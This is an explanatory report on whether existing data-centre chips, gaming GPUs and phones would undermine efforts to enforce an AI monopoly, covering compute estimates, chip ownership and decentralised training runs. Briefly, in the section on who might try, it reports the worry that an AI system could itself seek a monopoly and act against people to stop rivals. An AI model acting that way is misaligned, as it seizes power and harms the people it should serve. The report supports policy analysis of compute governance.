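# Existing Chips and Consumer Hardware as an Obstacle to Enforcing an AI Monopoly

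## What is the installed base, and why does it matter to a would-be AI monopolist?

The installed base is all the computing hardware that manufacturers have sold and that still works. It includes AI accelerators (chips built for AI work in data centres), the graphics processors in gaming PCs, and ordinary laptops and phones. It matters for AI policy because most controls, such as export rules, licences and factory inspections, govern the flow of new chips and not the hardware people already own. If a government orders a chipmaker to stop supplying a customer, the customer can still use the chips it bought last year.

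An ordinary export control can still work despite this, because slowing a rival down is often enough. A monopolist, here a state, coalition, company or AI system that tries to remain the only holder of the most advanced AI, must do more, because one competitor with enough old hardware could end the monopoly.

Most writing on the existing stock of chips concerns agreements between rival states, and two proposals discuss it in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit that regards superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs,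 track new chips and monitor existing ones.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, in July 2026. It describes, year by year, a scenario the project recommends, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move them into data centres that both countries can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the terms have to work even if each side expects the other to cheat.

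*AI chips*, a collection of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter is doubling about every nine months. If that continued for three years, everything sold up to now would make up roughly a sixteenth of the total. Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips would still matter, because the danger depends on the absolute number of chips that nobody monitors, and that number does not fall when other people buy more. This seems right for a treaty that has to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability. But a monopolist that keeps improving its own AI only has to stay ahead, so the existing chips' share of the total matters to it as well.

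### What the hardware does

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. Training a leading model is one enormous job in which thousands of accelerators exchange intermediate results for weeks or months, while inference can be split into many small, independent jobs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) estimates that running a single copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips, and notes that developers can often compress a model to run on weaker hardware. A scattered collection of chips that could never produce a leading model might therefore run one quite well if its weights had leaked or been published.

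The size of a computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, an accelerator that sold for about $34,000 on its release in 2022. *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, lists its peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and take half the space.

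A consumer GPU, a graphics processor sold for gaming or desktop work, is closer to an H100 than you would expect from its price. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) gives Nvidia's RTX 5090 a 16-bit speed of 209.5 trillion FLOP/s, about a fifth of the H100's. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, so it can't hold as large a model.

Consumer hardware falls far behind in the links between chips. An H100 can exchange data with the others in its server at 450 gigabytes (3,600 gigabits) a second. Scher and colleagues set a threshold of 25 gigabits a second between machines because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. Even a home connection at that threshold would carry less than a hundredth of what an H100 can exchange within its server.

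There is no sharp boundary between AI chips and other chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, so they base their rules on the total computing capacity of a group of chips, whatever the makers call them.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft uses 16-bit speed instead. The choice seldom changes the result much, because most chips are roughly twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, so their speeds relative to the H100 stay about the same.

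A bigger weakness of the H100-equivalent is that it compares rated speed and leaves out memory and links between chips. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report from the American think tank IFP, treats Nvidia's H200 as a memory-heavy H100 with the same processing performance. The H200 therefore counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, though it has 76% more memory and runs models better. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the speed of Amazon's Trainium2 at about 66% of an H100's, with a similar amount of memory. Three Trainium2s therefore count as about two H100s, even though they have about as much memory as three.

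In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of computing capacity that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as processing speed. By that measure, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured only in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents is therefore a fair guide to how much training a stock of chips could support, if the chips are well connected, but a poorer guide to how many models it could run.

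For training, one formula does most of the work:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of devices × FLOP/s per device × share of that speed achieved)

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite. A computation of that size would take about 94 days on 1,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers at half their rated speed, and nearly 13 years on 20 of them.

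The last term, the share of peak speed that chips actually achieve, is the least reliable. Datasheets list peak speeds, as *Transformative AI and Compute* points out, and real chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate the cost of training runs. Slow links can push the share far lower, and this term is the only part of the formula that accounts for them. If the 1,000 H100s achieved 5% instead of 50%, the 94 days would become more than two and a half years. The formula also assumes that the model fits on the devices and that the owners leave them switched on.

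Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That implies about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from each, which is more than an H100's peak 16-bit speed, so the estimate is presumably based on 8-bit arithmetic. The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic can by itself change the result by a factor of two, even with the same formula and the same chips.

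### Why hardware looked governable

Sastry and colleagues made the standard case for governing AI through its hardware in February 2024. Data, algorithms and trained models are information that anyone with a copy can duplicate, whereas chips are physical objects, and a chip that is busy with one person's work is unavailable for another's. The paper credits computing hardware with four useful properties. It is detectable, because large AI projects fill conspicuous buildings and draw a great deal of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because chips have known specifications and inspectors can count them. Finally, very few firms can make advanced chips.

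That last property still holds. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, describes the same bottleneck and adds that a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most complex manufacturing machines. This concentration gives a monopolist great power over the flow of new chips but almost none over chips that have left the factory, apart from what sales records provide. Even control over the flow is incomplete. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls.

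Detectability suffers most when chips are scattered, because it depends more on the cluster than on the individual chip. According to Sastry and colleagues, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. One accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. A footnote in the paper acknowledges that AI projects would be harder to detect if training across many sites, or on lower-quality chips, became practical.

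Whoever possesses a chip decides what runs on it, so when a chip is sold, the buyer gains the power to exclude others and the seller loses it. A monopolist who then tries to restrict the chip remotely may itself be shut out. Scher and colleagues give the simplest example, an owner who declines to update the firmware, the low-level software that controls how the device operates.

Quantifiability is the property of chips that weakens least after they are sold. An H100 has the same rated speed in a basement as in a data centre, but an enforcer no longer knows how many devices still work or where they are. Even an accurate count could understate what the chips' owners can do, because useful output also depends on how the chips are combined. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia design that gives one group of processors the memory-heavy part of inference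 and another group the calculation-heavy part, which gets more useful work from the hardware without changing its peak speed.

Sastry and colleagues expected hardware controls to work less well against small deployments, especially once a model's weights are public, and thought it unlikely that any single actor could control most of the inference capacity in devices such as phones. They also recommended not regulating small-scale computing at all, partly to protect privacy. Their argument supports control over large data centres, but a monopolist would also have to consider the hardware outside them.

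### Who might try, and with what options

A company, a government or an AI system could end up in this position. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the default outcome of the current race is that one company wins and its government then either gradually merges with it or seizes control. Scher and colleagues share this worry, and add that an AI system might act against people to stop them from building powerful competitors.

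A would-be monopolist that is a state can search premises and change the law, while a company needs a state to do both. The winner of the AI race would not necessarily own much of the hardware, either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide.

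A would-be monopolist can count, collect, disable or ignore the existing hardware. It must count chips before collecting them, since nobody can seize a chip without knowing where it is. Disabling chips remotely might avoid the need to find them, if their design allows it and their owners cannot prevent it. Ignoring hardware takes no effort, but is safe only while that hardware is too weak or too scattered to produce a serious rival. Both proposals combine these options: they would locate and monitor the large concentrations of AI chips and leave most people's existing computers alone.

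Their conclusions need adjusting for a single enforcer. Many of the measures in both exist to reassure rivals, such as foreign auditors in data centres and, in the MIRI draft, vetoes for each leading power. A monopolist needs no rival's agreement and could drop these measures, but it would also lose the main reason others have to cooperate. A country that gives up its secrets under a treaty learns that its rivals have stopped too, which a monopolist could not offer because it would not have stopped. Scher and colleagues would also add inducements to a treaty, such as security and access to AI infrastructure. Reporting rules and whistleblowers, on which the MIRI draft relies heavily, would probably reveal less to a monopolist, so an estimate of how many chips a treaty could find is likely to be too high for a monopolist that makes the same effort.

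Stronger AI might make up some of the difference. A monopolist would by definition have the most advanced systems, and could use them to search customs and sales records or look for flaws in firmware. It is hard to estimate how well this would work against owners who have decided to hide their hardware, and neither method would work on a chip that left no records and never goes online.

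## How much computing power is already in circulation, and who holds it?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI accelerators with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. The total for the end of 2026 is probably between 50 and 65 million. Five American companies own most of these accelerators. Consumer devices add a theoretical 9 to 50 million H100-equivalents, roughly, but that computing power is spread across billions of machines.

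### Data-centre accelerators

Chipmakers seldom disclose exactly how many AI chips they have sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the procedure for Nvidia, the largest seller. Epoch AI divides the AI computing revenue Nvidia reports each quarter among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by its average price. In the year to January 2023, for example, that revenue was $11.3 billion, mostly from the A100, the H100's predecessor, at $10,000 to $15,000 each. If all of it had come from A100s, Nvidia would have sold between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so that year's sales added roughly 240,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents.

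Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since given totals that allow a check on this method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives similar figures of 4.3 million and 2.54 million, but its Blackwell estimate is still 460,000 chips below Huang's total. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, rates a Blackwell B200 at about 2.5 H100s, so that shortfall would be worth over a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI is more confident about Nvidia than about any other company. For most of Epoch AI's estimates, the 90% interval extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

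The published totals have risen quickly, partly because each release covers a later date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that release to 8 January 2026 and adds that the hardware needs over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total at about 16 million for chips sold up to the third quarter of 2025 and about 20 million for the end of that year. A single extra quarter of sales therefore accounts for most of the difference between the January and May figures.

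*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents in place at the end of 2025 would become 66 million by the end of 2026. But that average includes an exceptional surge in 2023. Since 2024, quarterly additions have doubled every nine months, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were added that year. If additions grew 2.5 times again in 2026, they would come to about 33 million and bring the total to 53 million.

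Consistent with this, You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. These were equivalent to 2 million H100s, or a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025. Dean's April 2025 forecast was more cautious. It predicted 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which was slightly too low, and 40 million by the end of 2026.

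### Consumer devices

Epoch AI's count doesn't include consoles, laptops, phones or gaming cards, although some AI practitioners use gaming cards. The lower four rows of this table are therefore based on round assumptions about how many devices people still use and how fast a typical one is, so they give only the order of magnitude.

| Device class | Units in use | Typical 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Typical memory | H100-equivalents per unit | Class total (H100-equivalents) |
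| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre accelerators | About 20 million sold by end of 2025 | 300–2,500 | 80–190 GB | About 1 on average | About 20 million (50–65 million projected for end of 2026) |
| Consumer GPUs | 150–300 million | 20–50 | 8–12 GB | 0.02–0.05 | 3–15 million |
| Games consoles (current generation) | 100–130 million | 10–25 | 10–16 GB, shared | 0.01–0.025 | 1–3 million |
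| PCs and laptops with AI-capable chips but no separate GPU | 150–400 million | 5–20 | 8–32 GB, shared | 0.005–0.02 | 1–8 million |
| Phones | 4–5 billion | 1–5 | 4–12 GB, shared | 0.001–0.005 | 4–25 million |

"Shared" means that the AI software has to divide the memory with everything else the device is doing.

Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million AI accelerators had shipped by late 2025. Their combined computing power was also about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip is about as powerful as one H100, with older, weaker chips offsetting newer, stronger ones.

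For consumer GPUs, a starting point is Nvidia's statement in early 2024 that over 100 million of its RTX graphics processors were in use. Allowing for sales since then and for other makers, 200 million is a reasonable middle figure. Most are not top models. In 2025 the commonest cards in the monthly survey by Steam, the PC games shop, were mid-range ones such as the RTX 3060 and RTX 4060, which manage around 30 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. (Steam reports percentages of the users who take part, so the survey helps with the mix of cards but not with the total.) The multiplication is then:

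200 million cards × 30 trillion FLOP/s = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

6 × 10²¹ ÷ 989 trillion FLOP/s per H100 ≈ 6 million H100-equivalents

The same calculation for phones, with 4.5 billion devices at 3 trillion FLOP/s each, gives about 14 million. Phones surprisingly rank highest among the consumer classes, but this result depends heavily on the assumed speed. Many cheap or old phones have no processor designed for AI, while the best recent ones are faster than the range in the table.

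Consoles are easier to estimate because there are only a few models. Sony had sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5s by the middle of 2025, and each can do about 20 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. The PC row is less precise because makers usually advertise a laptop's AI speed in 8-bit operations (Microsoft requires 40 trillion a second for its Copilot+ label), and halving that figure gives only a rough idea of the 16-bit speed. There is also no agreed point at which an ordinary computer counts as AI-capable.

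Using the midpoint of each range, I estimate that consumer devices total about 25 million H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than all the accelerators sold by the end of 2025, but probably less than half of the accelerator stock a year later. Without phones, the total falls to about 11 million.

Averages also obscure the consumer hardware that is most useful for AI. Suppose that 2% of those 200 million graphics cards are top models with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, each worth about a sixth of an H100. Those 4 million cards would together equal nearly 700,000 H100s, and their owners would mostly have bought them for demanding work or games. An enforcer interested in consumer hardware would probably start with these cards.

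### Who owns the accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American data-centre operators, or hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs provided nearly 4 million of those. Meta had about 2.3 million.

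An enforcer that won over Google's management would gain control of 5 million H100-equivalents. To get the same amount from mid-range gaming cards, at 0.03 H100-equivalents each, it would need about 170 million cards, which is most of those in the table. These cards belong to individuals, internet cafés, schools and small firms in nearly every country, and no single owner holds a significant share.

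OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, mostly from the hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the capacity that five leading developers were using in December 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Together, the five were using about 6.1 million, or 30% of all the capacity sold.

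Who owns the chips affects who could plausibly enforce a monopoly. A government with authority over the five hyperscalers could cut off most of the leading AI developers by ordering the hyperscalers to stop renting them computing power, without seizing any chips. An AI company would be in a weak position to do the same because it depends on the hyperscalers itself. Google is the exception because it designs chips, owns more of them than anyone else and develops leading models.

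Ownership can also be legally complicated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies informally and notes that developers and outside investors own some data centres jointly with the company that uses them. Other clusters serve as collateral for loans. A government that wanted to take over the chips could find several parties with a claim to compensation, although it would at least be able to identify them.

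Owners other than the hyperscalers held 29% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, or nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies held a little over 5% of the world total and xAI about 3%. The rest, around a fifth of the world total, belonged to smaller cloud companies and a large group of customers that Epoch AI labels "Other" and can't break down fully.

That fifth, about 4 million H100-equivalents, is the part of the accelerator stock that should worry a monopolist most. Even one percent of the 2025 world stock is 200,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's list of record holders, that was the capacity of xAI's Colossus 1 in February 2025, when it was the largest AI data centre in the world.

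### Where the accelerators are

Bogaart and colleagues estimate from customs records and domestic production figures that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If those shares hold for a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, about 14 million are outside the United States. American companies own some of these, which would give the US government influence over them, but its police couldn't enter the sites without the host country's consent.

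China's share of the world's computing power is about twice as large when measured by where chips are located as when measured by which companies own them. Different methods and dates probably explain some of the gap, and so does smuggling. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, drawing on reporting by the *New York Times*, puts the holdings of Chinese companies at about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the beginning of 2024. The ownership figures exclude smuggled chips. Adding the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 raises China's total to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's stock.

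Companies can also use chips located in other countries. Chinese companies, for example, rent computing power from data centres abroad, which Epoch AI leaves out of those companies' totals. A monopolist that controlled every data centre in its own country would still have to check who was renting the computing power.

### Why the totals overstate usable capacity

Some of the accelerators sold so far are not yet running. Chipmakers usually record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a firm that still has to build the chips into servers, which then need installing. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and operation. If the delay is two quarters, only about 12 million of the 20 million sold were running. The gap is large because sales are growing fast, so much of the stock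 is only a few months old. This gap helps an enforcer, because chips are easier to intercept before they are in use and large shipments in transit have paperwork.

Many of the chips in use are already committed to other work. Google says that about half of its computing capacity for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and both Google and Meta use a great deal to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. This limits what the owners do with AI today, but a determined owner could soon move accelerators from ranking advertisements to training a model without buying anything, so an enforcer should count that capacity in full.

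The discount for consumer devices is much larger, because slow links and small memories restrict what they can do together and people bought them for other purposes. If the owners of 1% of the world's graphics cards volunteered them for a common project, it would have 2 million cards, or about 60,000 H100-equivalents. If each card ran for eight hours a day, that would equal 20,000 H100s running continuously, before any losses from the slow links. This is still a lot of computing power, but it's a tenth of what Colossus 1 had in February 2025, and up to 2 million people would have to cooperate.

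The computing power of phones should be discounted the most, because phones slow down when they get hot, drain their batteries in a few hours of heavy use, and seldom let outside software run in the background for long. The 4 to 25 million H100-equivalents listed for phones in the table should not worry a monopolist much, since a covert project would get more from a few thousand accelerators in a warehouse than from millions of phones.

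### The weakest parts of the count

Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, which makes the total too low. The data also include chips that have since broken or been scrapped, which makes it too high. Epoch AI argues that neither error matters much, because chips shipped in the past two years would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

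That defence is good if the aim is to measure the industry, but it works less well for an enforcer looking for hidden hardware, because old chips are the most likely to have left the big data centres. The A100s that Nvidia sold in the year to January 2023 would add less than 2% to the 2025 world total. Yet if half of them still work, that half has the computing power of 120,000 to 180,000 H100s, more than Colossus 1 had when it opened in 2024.

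Epoch AI's count also leaves out lower-grade chips. It treats sales of Nvidia's L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU, as zero because there is little information about them, though one analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 to 3 billion for 2023 alone. The count covers six chip designers, whereas GfxSpeak's *JPR releases Q2’26 AIP Quarterly Update report* (2026) describes a market survey that tracks 151 companies and more than 290 AI processors. Many of the processors in the survey are for cars, robots or factory equipment, and the six designers account for the large majority of capacity. Omitting the smaller makers therefore probably has little effect on the total, but a monopolist would still need a rule for their chips.

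Estimates of who owns chips can miss second-hand sales. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners using makers' disclosures, buyers' spending and analysts' reports, which mostly describe the original purchase. If a cloud company sells a rack of five-year-old servers to a dealer, the ownership figures become wrong, though the world total is still right. Resales of gaming cards are also hard to track, because a private sale may leave no record beyond an old advertisement. As the hyperscalers replace their hardware, some of the chips now held by a few companies could end up spread among many owners, unless the companies destroy what they retire.

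The world total also includes smuggled chips, since someone originally bought them from the maker, but smuggling distorts the breakdown by owner and country. Epoch AI's estimate for China ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the upper end exceeds the known holdings of all Chinese companies combined.

The total could miss some Chinese-made chips if analysts underestimate production. Epoch AI uses revenue figures for Nvidia, but for Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, it has to combine outside analysts' estimates of volume. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025 and has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, which may overstate their actual performance. An American monopolist could demand sales records from Nvidia, AMD and Google, but not from Huawei, whose chips come from a separate manufacturing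 chain. To count Huawei's chips, it would depend on intelligence agencies and the same analysts as everyone else.

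## Could an advanced model be trained on consumer or scattered hardware?

Developers can already train sizeable models over ordinary internet links. But the largest such runs used about a thousandth of the computation behind a leading 2025 model, and they ran on data-centre chips. Gaming cards could do more if someone gathered hundreds of thousands of them in one place. Training a leading model on devices that stay in people's homes looks much harder, because it would take millions of willing owners as well as better software.

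### Why training needs fast links

Training repeats the same procedure many thousands of times. The chips take a batch of text, use the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), and measure how wrong the predictions were. They use the errors to calculate a small change to every weight, and must combine these changes before starting the next batch. In a conventional run, they do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

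Developers split training across chips in two ways and usually combine them. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and the groups then average their updates so the copies stay identical. In model parallelism, each chip holds only part of the model, such as a few of its layers, and passes intermediate results to the chip that holds the next part.

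Large models need the second method because of memory. During training, a chip stores more than the weights: it also keeps the latest update to each weight and some running averages that help it decide how far to move that weight. A common recipe takes about 16 bytes per parameter (another word for a weight). For a model with a trillion parameters:

1 trillion parameters × 16 bytes = 16 terabytes

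16 terabytes ÷ 32 gigabytes per card = 500 cards

Holding a single copy of the model would take 500 RTX 5090s, not counting the memory needed for the text they are processing. It would take over 1,300 of the more typical 12-gigabyte cards.

The links are a bigger obstacle. An update for a 10-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per number, comes to 20 gigabytes. Over a home line that uploads 20 megabits a second:

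20 gigabytes × 8 = 160,000 megabits

160,000 ÷ 20 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes

The AI company Imbue describes a cluster of 4,088 H100s in which every chip has its own 400-gigabit link. The same transfer would take 0.4 seconds there.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3 over the internet. The model has 671 billion parameters and needed about 235,000 updates. At 60 megabits a second, a typical consumer upload speed, each update would take eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

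The speed of the link between sites matters much more than the distance. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 GPUs split between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen large sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a paper on the governance problems, treats training across data centres as a separate case from training by communities over the internet. A monopolist should therefore not judge a data centre by its size alone, since an owner could join several medium-sized ones together, though the sites involved are still large and few.

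### How to communicate less

Most attempts to train over the internet build on DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Every participant starts a round with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for a set number of steps. Each then subtracts its new weights from the old ones, and the group averages the differences:

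Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

Here M is the number of participants, θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round and θ_m is participant m's version at the end. A second optimiser (the rule that turns an update into new weights) applies Δ to the shared model, and the next round begins. This optimiser has momentum, so each step moves partly in the direction of earlier rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, notes that using it gives much better models than averaging everyone's weights.

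With 500 steps to a round, participants communicate 500 times less often. The original experiments found that this reduced quality only slightly, but the loss grows as more participants join because their copies of the model drift apart between rounds. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model. The real penalty could be quite different, because this estimate extends a trend measured on only eight participants.

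Later methods also shrink the messages. Participants can send each number with less precision (quantisation) or send only the largest changes (sparsification). SparseLoCo, the method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), does both. It cuts most of the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each block and rounds them to two bits. Each participant stores what it left out and adds it to later messages, so small changes arrive late instead of getting lost. The compressed message is about 146 times smaller than the full one. With 30 steps between messages, participants send roughly 4,400 times less data than if they exchanged full updates after every step.

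Machines that drop out also cause trouble, because in plain DiLoCo every participant waits for the slowest one. Streaming DiLoCo hides much of the communication delay by sending the update in pieces while training continues, but the participants still have to stay synchronized. Decoupled DiLoCo removes that requirement. A central program waits until a minimum number of participants have reported, or a little longer if there is time to spare, then combines their updates, giving more weight to participants that have processed more text.

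The Google team simulated a system of 2.4 million chips, each of which broke down about once a year, so that one failed every 13 seconds. When the chips trained as one group, the system did useful work 40% of the time, even with software that carries on without the failed chips. Splitting them into 16 independent groups raised that to 86%. This is encouraging for scattered training, but it doesn't show whether such training would work on home computers. Those would drop out far more often than once a year, and the team's real experiments used thousands of chips, not millions.

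None of this solves the memory problem, because every DiLoCo participant needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model. The alternative is model parallelism over the internet, with each machine holding a few layers. This suits large models better than small ones, because doubling a layer's width doubles the data a machine has to pass on but quadruples the calculation, so the machine spends a smaller share of its time waiting. According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis Research compressed the data passed between layers by up to 100 times. It used this approach to train an 8-billion-parameter model, and a slightly smaller one through a network of volunteers. If gaming cards ever help train a very large model, they will probably do it this way.

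### The largest runs so far

In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues described in *Covenant-72B* what they called the largest decentralised training run to date. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission. A validator program tested each participant's update on a sample of text to see if it improved the model, and the system rewarded updates that did. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

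"Suitable hardware" meant at least eight B200s, though, which together rent for about $50 an hour. These were data-centre machines, although they were spread across many places. An average of 17 participants with eight chips each comes to about 135 B200s, or roughly 340 H100-equivalents.

Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 2026 run by the company Macrocosmos that used model parallelism instead. Macrocosmos split a 100-billion-parameter model across 16 individual A100s and ran three copies, using 48 chips in five American data centres. The table compares these two runs with INTELLECT-1, an earlier record holder. The compute totals use the standard approximation of 6 training FLOP per parameter per token.

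| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Hardware | Share of time spent training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 machines with 8 H100s each | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Up to 20 participants, usually with 8 B200s each | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 single A100s in 5 data centres | 82% |
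| Grok 4 (2025), for comparison | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 5 × 10²⁶ | xAI's own data-centre chips | Undisclosed |

Covenant-72B's 94.5% in the last column is the share of time spent training, not the share of the chips' rated speed that was achieved. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds. The run's batch size and timing imply that the chips achieved a little over a fifth of their rated speed, compared with the 50% that Scher and colleagues assume for training runs. Most of that loss must have occurred inside the participants' own machines, since exchanging updates over the internet took only 5.5% of the time.

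The run also shows that memory is now a bigger obstacle for home users than slow links. Each compressed update was about 2 gigabytes, which the 20-megabit home line from the earlier example could upload in 13 minutes, well within a round. Downloading everyone else's updates would require a fast fibre connection. But 72 billion parameters at 16 bytes each need 1.15 terabytes of memory. Eight B200s have that much, whereas a home user would need 36 RTX 5090s.

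On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023, scored 65.6%, and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, where guessing gets 25%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with Llama 2 isn't well controlled, and better training data could have made up for losses elsewhere. But there is some separate evidence that the losses are small. According to Epoch AI, INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as a conventional model of the same period that took a similar amount of computation. These models seem to be weak mostly because their training runs were small.

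Orion-100B showed that the training setup works, but it is not yet a trained model. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days to save money. Training ran at about 65% of the speed the same chips would have reached side by side, which is impressive for single GPUs on connections of around a gigabit a second. But at 9,000 tokens a second, training on a trillion tokens would have taken three and a half years. Cruz lists consumer machines as the last of four remaining steps, after mixed hardware, interruptible hardware and untrusted participants. *DiLoCoX* (2025) had already reported pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit network, so model size alone is a poor measure of progress.

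Scattered hardware is better suited to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Generating the attempts is inference, which machines can do separately, using a version of the model that is a few updates old. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, and the machines generating attempts supplied four times as much computing power as those updating the weights. But the company started with QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba. As reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of the work of making an advanced model, scattered chips will be able to do more of that work, provided their owners can get a good model to start from.

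### How far it could grow

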